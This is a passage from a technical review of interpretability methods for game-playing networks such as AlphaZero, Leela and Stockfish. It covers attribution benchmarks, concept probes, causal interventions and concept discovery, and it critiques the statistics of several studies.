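| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 4.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 2.78 |
| Saliency map | 0.53 | 14.17 |

Feature ablation removes parts of the input one at a time. The other three methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in its input. Mücke and Pfahler name integrated gradients as the closest match for checkmate, which is correct by Euclidean distance. But Euclidean distance depends on the size of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten would make the distance much larger without changing the ranking of the squares. Correlation distance (one minus the correlation) doesn't depend on scale, and by that measure ablation is far closer, with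 a correlation of about 0.95.

Ablation also has an advantage here, since the program marked the squares by removing pieces. For positions without check, the marked squares are those that the opponent controls, and many of them are empty. A method that removes pieces can't assign importance to an empty square. None of the methods had a correlation above 0.1 with the marked squares for these positions. The correlations could be low because the methods failed, because the network used some other rule, or because the methods measure something different from what the squares mark.

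Mücke and Pfahler suggest replacing the network with a program that applies the rules directly, which would remove any doubt about the model. They also suggest other targets, such as which side has more material, which would bring the benchmark closer to the evaluations that chess surrogates explain. Their current classifier only recognises check and checkmate.

Tests with known answers can also show why an attribution method gives a feature a high score. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that features marked as important must contain information about the target, and concluded that attributions depend mainly on how much a feature stands out. In chess, a queen might therefore receive a high attribution score partly because it is conspicuous in the input.

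### Removing pieces and playing on

When nobody knows the correct explanation, the game can provide a partial test. If a piece matters, a player who loses it should win less often. Pálsson and Björnsson tried this in a 2021 study that Pálsson's dissertation reprints. They used Breakthrough, a game in which pieces move forward one square, capture diagonally, and win by reaching the far side of the board. Draws are impossible.

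One study trained an agent similar to AlphaZero on a board of five columns and six rows, then compared seven methods for scoring the importance of each piece. Three of them were LIME, Shapley values estimated from random orderings of the pieces, and occlusion, which removes one piece and records the change in the network's value estimate. The other four used the network's internal calculations, mostly its gradients.

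In the first test, they took 10,000 positions from the agent's games against itself. The agent played on from each position twice, once as it stood and once without the piece that a given method ranked highest for the player to move. The table shows how often that player won:

| Piece removed | Level positions | Positions with a value near 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 90% |
| Highest by occlusion | 31% | 50% |
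| Highest by LIME | 34% | 51% |
| Highest by Shapley values | 38% | 51% |
| Highest by input times gradient | 49% | 66% |

Occlusion did best, but the test closely resembles occlusion itself, which finds the piece whose removal changes the network's value most. The test then removes that piece. Input times gradient did poorly because, in level positions, removing its top piece hardly changed the network's value. The study doesn't include results for removing a randomly chosen piece, which would have been a useful baseline.

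The second test started from positions where the player to move was a slight favourite and removed that player's pieces one at a time, beginning with those ranked least important. With a good ranking, the winning chances should stay high for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley values did best, while occlusion and input times gradient did notably worse than the rest.

Occlusion may do worse on this test because some pieces can replace each other. Suppose either of two defenders can stop an attack. Removing only one makes no difference, so occlusion scores both at zero, and the test soon removes both. Shapley values give each defender some credit because their calculation includes boards where the other is already missing. Pálsson and Björnsson similarly attribute the success of LIME and Shapley values to their ability to capture interactions between pieces.

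LIME and Shapley values also gave high scores to the piece that won the game four half-moves later. Occlusion and input times gradient gave it much lower scores. The results therefore favour occlusion for finding a single piece that the player must keep, and LIME and Shapley values for identifying a group of pieces that is enough to win.

The researchers then fitted a second layer of surrogates, tree models that predict a piece's importance score from features such as its row and whether it is the most advanced piece. In the three examples they show, row was by far the strongest predictor for Shapley values and integrated gradients, and the strongest by a smaller margin for occlusion. This makes sense in a game where the goal is to reach the far side. However, they don't report how well these trees predicted the scores, which is the most basic check.

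### Letting the surrogate play

The most demanding practical test is to let the surrogate make the agent's decisions. Unlike a test on recorded positions, this can show whether small errors add up over a game and lead to positions that the agent would never have reached, where the surrogate may be even less accurate.

For a surrogate of a chess network, the fairest version of the test would keep the search the same and replace only the evaluation. Search makes the test harder because it favours positions that the surrogate overrates. Suppose a player has 30 equally good moves, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03. The highest-scoring move will be overrated by about 0.06 on average. A deep search compares far more positions and can find much larger errors.

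The video-game studies in the previous section used this test, and the surrogate with the smallest error didn't always do best, as with the Linear Model U-Trees in Mountain Car. The chess and Go studies used their surrogates to interpret evaluations rather than to choose moves.

Two evaluation functions can support play of similar strength while differing considerably on individual positions, as in the chess program Stockfish. Its neural network added 80 Elo points, so a program with the hand-written evaluation should score about 39% against one with the network. Yet a weighted sum of the hand-written terms explained only half of the variance in a later network's evaluations.

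### Different formulas with the same outputs

A surrogate can match an agent's evaluations on every position tested and still explain them incorrectly. Suppose a network adds 0.1 to White's evaluation when White has castled, while an otherwise identical surrogate adds 0.1 when White's rooks protect each other. If every position in the sample has both features or neither, the two will agree on all of them, and adding more positions of the same kind won't reveal the difference. If the positions after each legal move also have both features or neither, the surrogate will rank the moves as the network does.

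One way to expose the difference is to fit two surrogates with different features and look for positions where their predictions are furthest apart. The network's evaluations of those positions should be closer to one surrogate's predictions than to the other's. In this example, a position with a castled king and separated rooks would be enough to distinguish them. Features that overlap more, such as material and mobility, are harder to tell apart.

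A surrogate can match the network's evaluation of every legal position and still calculate it differently. For example, a program can find the material balance by counting the pieces on the board, or by starting from zero at the beginning of the game and updating the total after every capture and promotion. Both methods always give the same number. To find out which method a network uses, researchers have to examine its internal activations or change them and observe the effect.

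## Does the network itself use the features that the surrogate names?

Researchers can study a network with probes, which read concepts from its activations, or with interventions, which change the activations or the position itself and measure the effect on the output. Most research on chess concepts relies on probes, which are much easier to run, but a probe can't show that the network uses the concepts the probe reads.

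### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for well over a hundred chess concepts at every layer of AlphaZero and at many stages of its training. For a concept $c$ and a layer $l$, the probe is a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations, $z^l(x)$. Over $N$ training positions, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(w^{\top}z^{l}(x)+b-c(x)\big)^2+\lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\big).$$

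The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The resulting "sparse" probe uses only a small part of the layer. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights and 100,000 training positions could easily fit accidental patterns.

The researchers used 30,000 further positions to choose $\lambda$ and another 30,000 to calculate $R^2$, which here measures how well the activations predict the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate, they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0, 80% accuracy scores 0.6 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

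One control for these scores is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input, the encoded board that enters the network. Every concept is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information about it, but a layer can make that information easier to extract. Comparing the scores shows how much easier the network has made it. For example, a probe can recover the number of pieces a player has from any layer, from the raw input, and even from an untrained network, so a high score for that concept is not evidence of learning.

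The other control replaces the concept's values with random numbers. A probe should fail to predict these on new positions. If it succeeded, its scores for real concepts would mean little.

The sparsity penalty also affects the scores. If one weighted sum of activations recovers White's piece count and another recovers Black's, subtracting them gives a weighted sum that recovers the difference. Yet the probes could recover the difference only after AlphaZero had trained, and they did better in later layers. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which keeps a probe from using enough activations to count all the pieces. A low score can therefore mean that the information is present but spread across too many activations for a sparse probe to recover.

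### What the probes found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw Stockfish's evaluation function or any human game, but its activations predict Stockfish 8's total score surprisingly well. After ten layers, $R^2$ exceeds 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. Early in training it is very low, which rules out the explanation that any large network would do as well. (The positions where this probe fails most badly have something in common, as the next section describes.)

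Material accounts for much of the variance in Stockfish's hand-written score, so a probe that recovered little else could do fairly well. A probe for material alone would provide a baseline, like the material count in the previous section.

The probes for specific threats give clearer evidence of computation. Their accuracy for checks and queen captures rises over the first several layers. This fits the network's design, in which each filter covers only a three-by-three block of squares, so information about a bishop's diagonal takes several layers to cross the board. Accuracy for the opponent's mating threats keeps rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead, including at the opponent's moves, before any search begins.

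Many of the concepts that were hard to recover concern pawns. This may again be an effect of the penalty, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece. The score for Stockfish's threats term was also fairly low, although the probes could recover particular threats accurately. AlphaZero may put a different value on each threat, or it may encode threats in a form that a sparse weighted sum can't capture.

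In the fully trained network, information on threats and imbalance is easiest to read at an early layer, and the scores drop sharply in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate results, then either discards them or re-encodes them in a nonlinear form. If so, a researcher who examined only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network had never computed them.

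In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson show that a fall in a probe's accuracy can be misleading. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It compressed the 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and rebuilt the position almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe's accuracy at detecting White's queen in the compressed layer rose and then fell. While it fell, the accuracy in the reconstruction was still rising or had already reached 100%, so the information must have passed through the compressed layer. A probe with two hidden layers followed the true trend much better.

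AlphaZero's layers have 16,384 activations instead of 32, so it has less need to compress. The experiment shows that re-encoding can cause a drop like the one for threats, but not that re-encoding caused the drop for threats.

### Reading a concept, predicting with it and changing it

A probe, a surrogate and an intervention support different claims about a concept. An example from the section on overlapping features makes the difference clear. There, an evaluation equalled material exactly, and mobility had a correlation of 0.7 with material. Suppose a network computes this evaluation, and one of its activations also happens to hold the mobility score:

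| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain mobility | Fit a probe for mobility | $R^2 = 1$ |
| Mobility predicts the evaluation | Fit a surrogate with mobility alone | $R^2 = 0.49$ |
| Mobility affects the evaluation | Change the mobility activation and run the rest of the network | No change |

Mobility passes the first two tests, but the network does not use it. A surrogate that also included material would give mobility a weight of zero, but someone would first have to think of including material.

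The AlphaZero results for threats and imbalance show that one of the first two claims can be true without the other. Both concepts can be read from the trained network's early layers, but less well from later ones. In the surrogate for the value head, threats has a substantial weight, while imbalance has a weight close to zero. Neither method tested whether changing the network's information about threats would change its evaluation, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

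### Do the most readable concepts matter most?

Researchers often treat a probe's accuracy as a sign of how important a concept is. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested this on Stockfish 15.1 by retraining its network without any of the positions where a given concept held, such as "only one side has a queen". This removed less than 14% of the training data for any concept. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, with searches 14, 15 and 16 half-moves deep.

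| Positions withheld from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson invented the last concept as a control that should be irrelevant, and withholding it made no significant difference. The other results mostly agree with chess teaching, in which a pair of bishops is worth more than a pair of knights.

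The researchers then probed the network's second layer for each concept, using a million positions from Lichess. They compared a linear probe, a probe made of decision trees and a small neural network. They also measured how far the accuracy fell when the concept was missing from the training data, and how far the accuracy exceeded that of an untrained network. The table shows how well each measure tracked the Elo losses. The errors come from predicting each concept's loss with a formula fitted to the other five.

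| Measure | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, neural probe | Error in Elo, linear probe | Error in Elo, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.73 | 9.61 | 8.84 |
| Fall in accuracy when the concept is withheld | 0.83 | 0.92 | 5.68 | 3.68 |
| Gain in accuracy over an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.48 | 8.90 |

Pálsson and Björnsson call the correlation between probe accuracy and importance moderate, but the errors in predicting Elo loss suggest that accuracy is even less useful than that. Ignoring the probes and guessing the average loss of the other five concepts gives an error of about 10.2 Elo points, only slightly worse than the 9.61 from the linear probe. For example, the probes detected a bishop-pair advantage and a knight-pair advantage about equally well, but withholding the bishop-pair concept led to twice the Elo loss.

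The fall in accuracy does much better, but measuring it requires training a restricted network, and anyone who has that network can find the concept's importance directly by having it play.

The study also has only six concepts, so its correlations are rough. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the one of 0.92. The study still gives good examples of accuracy and importance disagreeing. The margins on the Elo losses reflect the number of games but not how much two networks trained on the same data would differ by chance.

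Withholding positions from training also doesn't completely remove a concept. The network that had never seen a position where only one side had a queen still assigned the queen a value, about half a pawn lower than usual. It had presumably learned most of the queen's value from other positions. For the less important concepts, probes detected the concept about as well in the restricted network as in the full one, even though the restricted network had been trained on no examples of it.

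Elo also reflects both how much a concept matters when it occurs and how often it occurs, so a network could rely heavily on a rare concept yet lose few Elo points without it. Because both sides searched at least 14 half-moves deep, the search could also make up for some of the gaps in the evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson add that withholding a concept may remove correlated knowledge too. They used a surrogate to look for such damage, and most of the changes they found were expected. For example, the network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop.

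### Finding a pattern and playing it

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether a network uses a feature. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their own two edges of the board wins. Pieces never move, and draws are impossible.

Hex players learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and connects the pieces anyway. Lovering and colleagues chose nine patterns. Some show where to play, while others show where not to, such as in "dead" cells that can't affect the result.

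For each pattern, the researchers fitted probes to 2,500 artificial boards. The boards without the pattern had the same pieces as the boards with it, but the pattern's pieces were scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns' meaning in Hex. They then subtracted the accuracy on the rearranged boards from the accuracy on the originals. If a probe scored 95% on the originals and 80% on the rearranged boards, only the 15-point difference would count as evidence that the network had learned something about Hex.

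They then gave the agent 100 positions for each pattern, which it could win only by playing the pattern correctly. In the bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. In the dead-cell test, the agent passed if it never filled the dead cells during the rest of the game.

The probes found the patterns, and by the end of training the agent could use every pattern that shows where to play. The agent with search passed the tests earlier in training than the policy network alone did. This suggests that search finds a pattern first and the network later learns it from the games that search produces. Patterns that could win immediately were easiest to read in the final layers, and those that would only help later in the game in the middle layers.

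Reading a pattern and playing it correctly could still depend on different parts of the network. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on boards where its activations fail to show the pattern. They also note that the agent could pass every test of its moves by following a more general rule, such as blocking a chain that the opponent is about to complete. The pass rates differed a little between patterns, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a single rule could be harder to apply to some patterns than to others.

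### Why changing one concept is difficult

The usual way to rule out such explanations is to change the concept while keeping everything else the same. On a chessboard this is often impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that stands between its own king and an enemy rook or bishop. We might want to know how much the threat of losing the queen affects the network's evaluation. But moving the queen out of the line of attack leaves the king in check, and removing the attacking piece changes material, mobility and king safety.

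Similarly, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe for castling could be reading the network's information about connected rooks, much as the surrogate in the previous section attributed the effect of castling to the rooks.

Researchers can also change the activations from which a probe reads the concept, instead of changing the board. This tests whether the network uses that part of its activations, which is closer to what we want to know. But the edit may create a combination of activations that no position produces. For instance, the edited activations could indicate that the queen is under attack while others indicate that there is no queen on the board. The later layers were never trained on such a combination, so their output may be meaningless.

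The edit may also fail to isolate the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson cite research by Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in which removing the information a probe had found did not completely remove the concept and sometimes destroyed other information the model needed. The probe had used features that were only correlated with the concept, so the removal deleted those too.

### Switching features on and off in Leela

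In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing the concepts in advance. A single unit of a network often takes part in many unrelated computations, so they trained replacement layers that imitate each layer of a Leela network with a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They call these units features, and work out what each one detects after training by looking at the squares where it is most active. The replacement layers are also surrogates, but for parts of the network rather than for its evaluation.

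They checked many of these interpretations with rules written as code. They interpreted one feature as being active on squares that an enemy rook covers along its row. The rule held in 99.3% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 23.8% of the squares that satisfied the rule. The interpretation is therefore accurate but too broad, and the feature probably detects a narrower type of rook coverage. For some tactical features, the rule held in only about two thirds of cases.

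Two features in the last layer are active when the network predicts a value above 0.8 or below −0.8, and the rules agreed in 90% and 83% of cases. But the causal tests measured move probabilities, not the evaluation.

The main example is a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues changed individual features and let the rest of the original network run:

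| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's influence on h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the output of these features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "enemy rook covers this square" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

The rook result is good evidence that the network uses that feature. Black's rook doesn't protect h7, and when the researchers changed the activations as if it did, the checkmate became much less likely. Blocking the bishop's influence had a small effect, which Lin and colleagues attribute to several layers carrying the same information. The drop to 0.7% is harder to interpret. Subtracting a feature's output once removes it, but subtracting it twice leaves the opposite of its normal contribution, and the network may never enter such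 a state.

The last two rows help with that problem. Switching off the pawn feature had almost the same effect as removing the pawn from the board, so this edit probably didn't produce nonsense. It also exposed a flaw in the network, because the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate.

Lin and colleagues attribute the flaw to an overestimate of the need to defend. With the pawn feature switched off, a feature related to queen exchanges became 37% less active, and they infer that the queen now appeared unprotected. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.62%, compared with more than 60 percentage points when they switched off the pawn feature, so their explanation accounts for only a small part of the effect. They present the position as a case study and tested only one network architecture.

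Even a well-supported causal result may apply only under particular conditions. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. He removed each of its 128 attention heads (the units that pass information between squares) in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. With the positions and weights held fixed, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks by 0.88 layers in a network of eight. A claim about where such a network computes a concept therefore needs to specify the skill setting as well as the layer.

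### When the value head and the policy head disagree

Leela's value head and policy head take the same final layer as input, but they can favour different moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in puzzles with one clearly best move. They studied the policy head of a 15-layer Leela network without search. To see which move each layer favoured, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head.

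In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final output did not. The researchers call these "forgotten" puzzles. They collected 8,648 that met strict conditions, including that the network would find the rest of the solution after the first move was played. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the policy head's top move.

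Two of their examples show how wide the gap can be. The expected scores below combine the value head's probabilities of a win and a draw, from the perspective of the player solving the puzzle:

| Puzzle | Position | Policy's probability of the move | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice | Before the move | | 0.15 |
| | After the solution, Qxc8+ | 28.7% | 1.00 |
| | After the policy's choice, Qxa7 | 63.7% | 0.01 |
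| Rook sacrifice | Before the move | | 0.16 |
| | After the solution, Rxg4+ | 12.1% | 0.99 |
| | After the policy's choice, Rf1+ | 40.4% | 0.14 |

A surrogate that copied this value head perfectly would rank the solution above the policy's choice in both puzzles, and in 97.0% of all the forgotten puzzles. It would explain the network's evaluations correctly but could not explain the network's choice of move. It would also be misleading about the position before the move. In the first puzzle, White can force checkmate, but the surrogate would explain why White's expected score is only 0.15. The value head's evaluation reflects the win only after the sacrifice, when checkmate is one move closer.

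The 97.0% covers only some of the puzzles that the policy gets wrong. The network failed to solve 11.4% of a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. Other figures in the paper imply that about 450 of these roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. In the rest, no layer found the solution.

An intermediate layer could also find a solution by luck, since there are many layers and the early ones play badly. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the network was looking ahead. Earlier research had identified an attention head that passes information from the destination of the player's second move (the third move overall) to the destination of the first. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing the connection between these two squares affected the solution's score more than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy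 in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. These results make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the forgotten puzzles.

To find out why the final output changes, the researchers measured which concepts each layer's moves tend to improve. If $\pi_l(m)$ is the probability that layer $l$ gives to move $m$, and $x_m$ is the position after that move, the layer's preference for concept $c$ is

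$$\Delta c_l=\sum_m \pi_l(m)\,\big[c(x_m)-c(x)\big].$$

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30% to one that removes 20, its preference for king safety is the weighted average, +1. Using Stockfish 8's definitions, the researchers found that the last layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then calculated which change to the activations would most affect the final policy's preference for reducing threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction at one of the network's last layers. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

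Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the solutions that look-ahead finds. The intervention shows that a less cautious policy solves more of these puzzles, which makes sense because 87.3% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice. It doesn't show that the network contains anything like Stockfish's threats term, because the researchers chose the change for its effect on the moves, without locating the concept inside the network. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change does more than restore solutions the network had already found. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how the network implements these preferences.

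In normal play, Leela's search uses the policy head to guide which moves it explores and the value head to evaluate the positions that follow. With enough search, Leela solves forgotten puzzles again, because the high evaluations of positions after the solution outweigh the low probability that the policy head initially gave it. A surrogate of the value head can therefore explain more about a move that Leela chooses after a long search than about one that the policy head chooses without search.

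## What do human-named concepts fail to capture?

A surrogate can give credit only to the features on its list. If the network's evaluation also depends on something else, the surrogate either credits the effect to a listed feature or leaves it in the error. Suppose the network computes

$$f = w_1c_1 + \dots + w_kc_k + u,$$

where $u$ is the effect of a missing feature. The listed features can usually predict part of $u$, so we can write $u = a_1c_1 + \dots + a_kc_k + r$, where $r$ is uncorrelated with all of them. Least squares then gives feature $j$ a weight of $w_j + a_j$ instead of $w_j$, and $r$ becomes the surrogate's error.

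A missing feature is harder to notice when it correlates strongly with a listed one, because leaving it out adds less error. In an earlier example, king safety was missing from the list, and mobility received a weight of 0.6 because the two had a correlation of 0.6. Mobility accounted for 36% of the variance due to king safety, and the other 64% became error. With a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% would become error.

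Stockfish's thirteen terms leave half of the variance in its network's evaluations unexplained. Some of that error may come from the surrogate's form rather than its list of terms, so the unexplained half does not measure how much the network's evaluations depend on concepts that people have not named.

### What the largest errors had in common

Errors are more informative if the positions behind them share a feature. McGrath and colleagues looked for a shared feature in the largest errors of the probe that predicts Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations after ten blocks. They selected the test positions with squared errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the predicted score favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12, often without giving up a piece in return.

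This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, and they didn't adjust the cutoff. The pattern is also far too regular to be an accident. Even if White could capture the queen in one position out of five, which would be unusually often, the chance of this being possible in all 12 positions would be about four in a billion.

The cause is how the two programs search. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for a hanging queen, as the first section explained, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The activations the probe uses probably reflect the material balance after the exchange, which matches Stockfish's score in quiet positions but not in these 12.

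These errors came from a probe, not from the surrogate for AlphaZero's value head. The two models predict in opposite directions, so the same disagreement should produce opposite errors:

| Model | Input | Output to predict | Error when White can capture the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | AlphaZero's activations | Stockfish 8's score | Too favourable to White |
| Value surrogate | Stockfish 8's concepts | AlphaZero's value | Probably not favourable enough to White |

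The last entry is an inference, because the outlier analysis covers only the probe.

Any beginner could name the feature behind the outliers, and McGrath and colleagues had a concept for whether a player can capture the enemy queen. A researcher could add such a feature to a surrogate, refit it, and see what the largest remaining errors have in common. But a researcher can learn little from 15 positions about the ordinary errors in the other 29,985, and McGrath and colleagues expect that many errors are simply failures of the regression.

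### Whose king safety?

"King safety" in these studies is a formula from one version of Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 to relate their results to earlier observations about AlphaZero's games.

How well even a basic concept like material can be predicted from AlphaZero's layers depends on how it is defined. Stockfish 8's material term adjusts the piece count according to the position. After about 100,000 training steps, this term becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. But the plain difference in piece counts becomes easier to predict in later layers. A reader who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the later layers lose information about material.

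When a formula has several parts, a poor fit can mean that the network lacks the concept or that it weighs the parts differently. Suppose king safety is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, pawn shelter and enemy attackers, which vary equally. A surrogate can receive either the total or the two parts as separate features:

| What the network's evaluation uses | $R^2$ with the total | $R^2$ with separate parts |
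|---|---|---|
| Both parts equally | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both parts, with shelter counting three times as much | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shelter only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| An unlisted feature with a correlation of 0.5 with each part | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two networks look the same if we consider only the total, but considering the parts separately shows that one network uses half of the human concept and the other uses something else.

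The low probe score for threats in the previous section is ambiguous in the same way. But it matters less for a probe than for a surrogate if the network and Stockfish value threats differently. A surrogate that receives Stockfish's total can't reweight the individual threats, while a probe's weights are fitted. If the probe can read each threat separately, it can add them up using Stockfish's values, whatever the network does with them later. Different values lower the probe's score only if the network stores just its own total, or if the sparsity penalty stops the probe from using all the parts.

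For many concepts, the probes stop improving after about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 blocks. In the journal version of their study, McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute "features outside our concept set".

### Searching for concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for such features without starting from a human list. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *PNAS*, titled *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

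They represent a concept as a vector $v$, a direction in the activations of one layer. The product $v^{\top}z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in activations $z$. To find a vector, they run AlphaZero's search from a position and compare the line of play it chooses with an inferior one:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every move } t \text{ up to } T.$$

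Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and inferior lines. The concept must be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the inferior one, and the minimisation keeps the vector sparse. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides. The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They also compare the chosen line with inferior lines that branch off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

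They first tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. In AlphaZero's 19th layer, the inequalities held on new examples 99% of the time for piece concepts, 92% for strategic puzzle themes and only 76% for Stockfish's concepts, compared with about 50% for a random vector. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme in AlphaZero's activations also helped its policy head solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these vectors affect its moves.

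To find new concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the vectors by teachability. For each vector, they collected other positions where it separated the chosen line from an inferior one. They then looked for a "student", an earlier copy of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through a small set, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

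Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first group also improved more on the random test positions, so the chosen positions may teach good chess in general as well as a particular concept.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers collected AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In the 19th layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from the human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

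The novelty filter compares games, not knowledge. A grandmaster may know an idea perfectly well but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach the remaining concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four different concepts, with no labels or verbal explanations. For each concept, the player tried four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal article gives these results without saying which player is which:

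| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players solved more puzzles, although the fourth solved only one more. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error appears too small, because no set of whole-number changes that fits the published counts has a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error, rather than seven times. This is still reasonable evidence that the players improved, but it doesn't show why.

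The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The possibility is harder to dismiss because AI students trained on one concept's positions also played better in other positions. Testing players on a concept they had not studied would help separate priming from learning the concept. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final phase but then chose another.

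One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combines better piece placement with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so in one line White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

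The grandmaster knew the name for each part of this plan. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in when they treat a concept as relevant. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Its training also gives no extra reward for winning quickly.

If they are right, adding more named concepts to a surrogate won't be enough. Its weights will also need to change with the position, as in a linear model tree. The grandmaster study doesn't show how much its concepts would improve a surrogate of the value head, because the method selects them to explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another.

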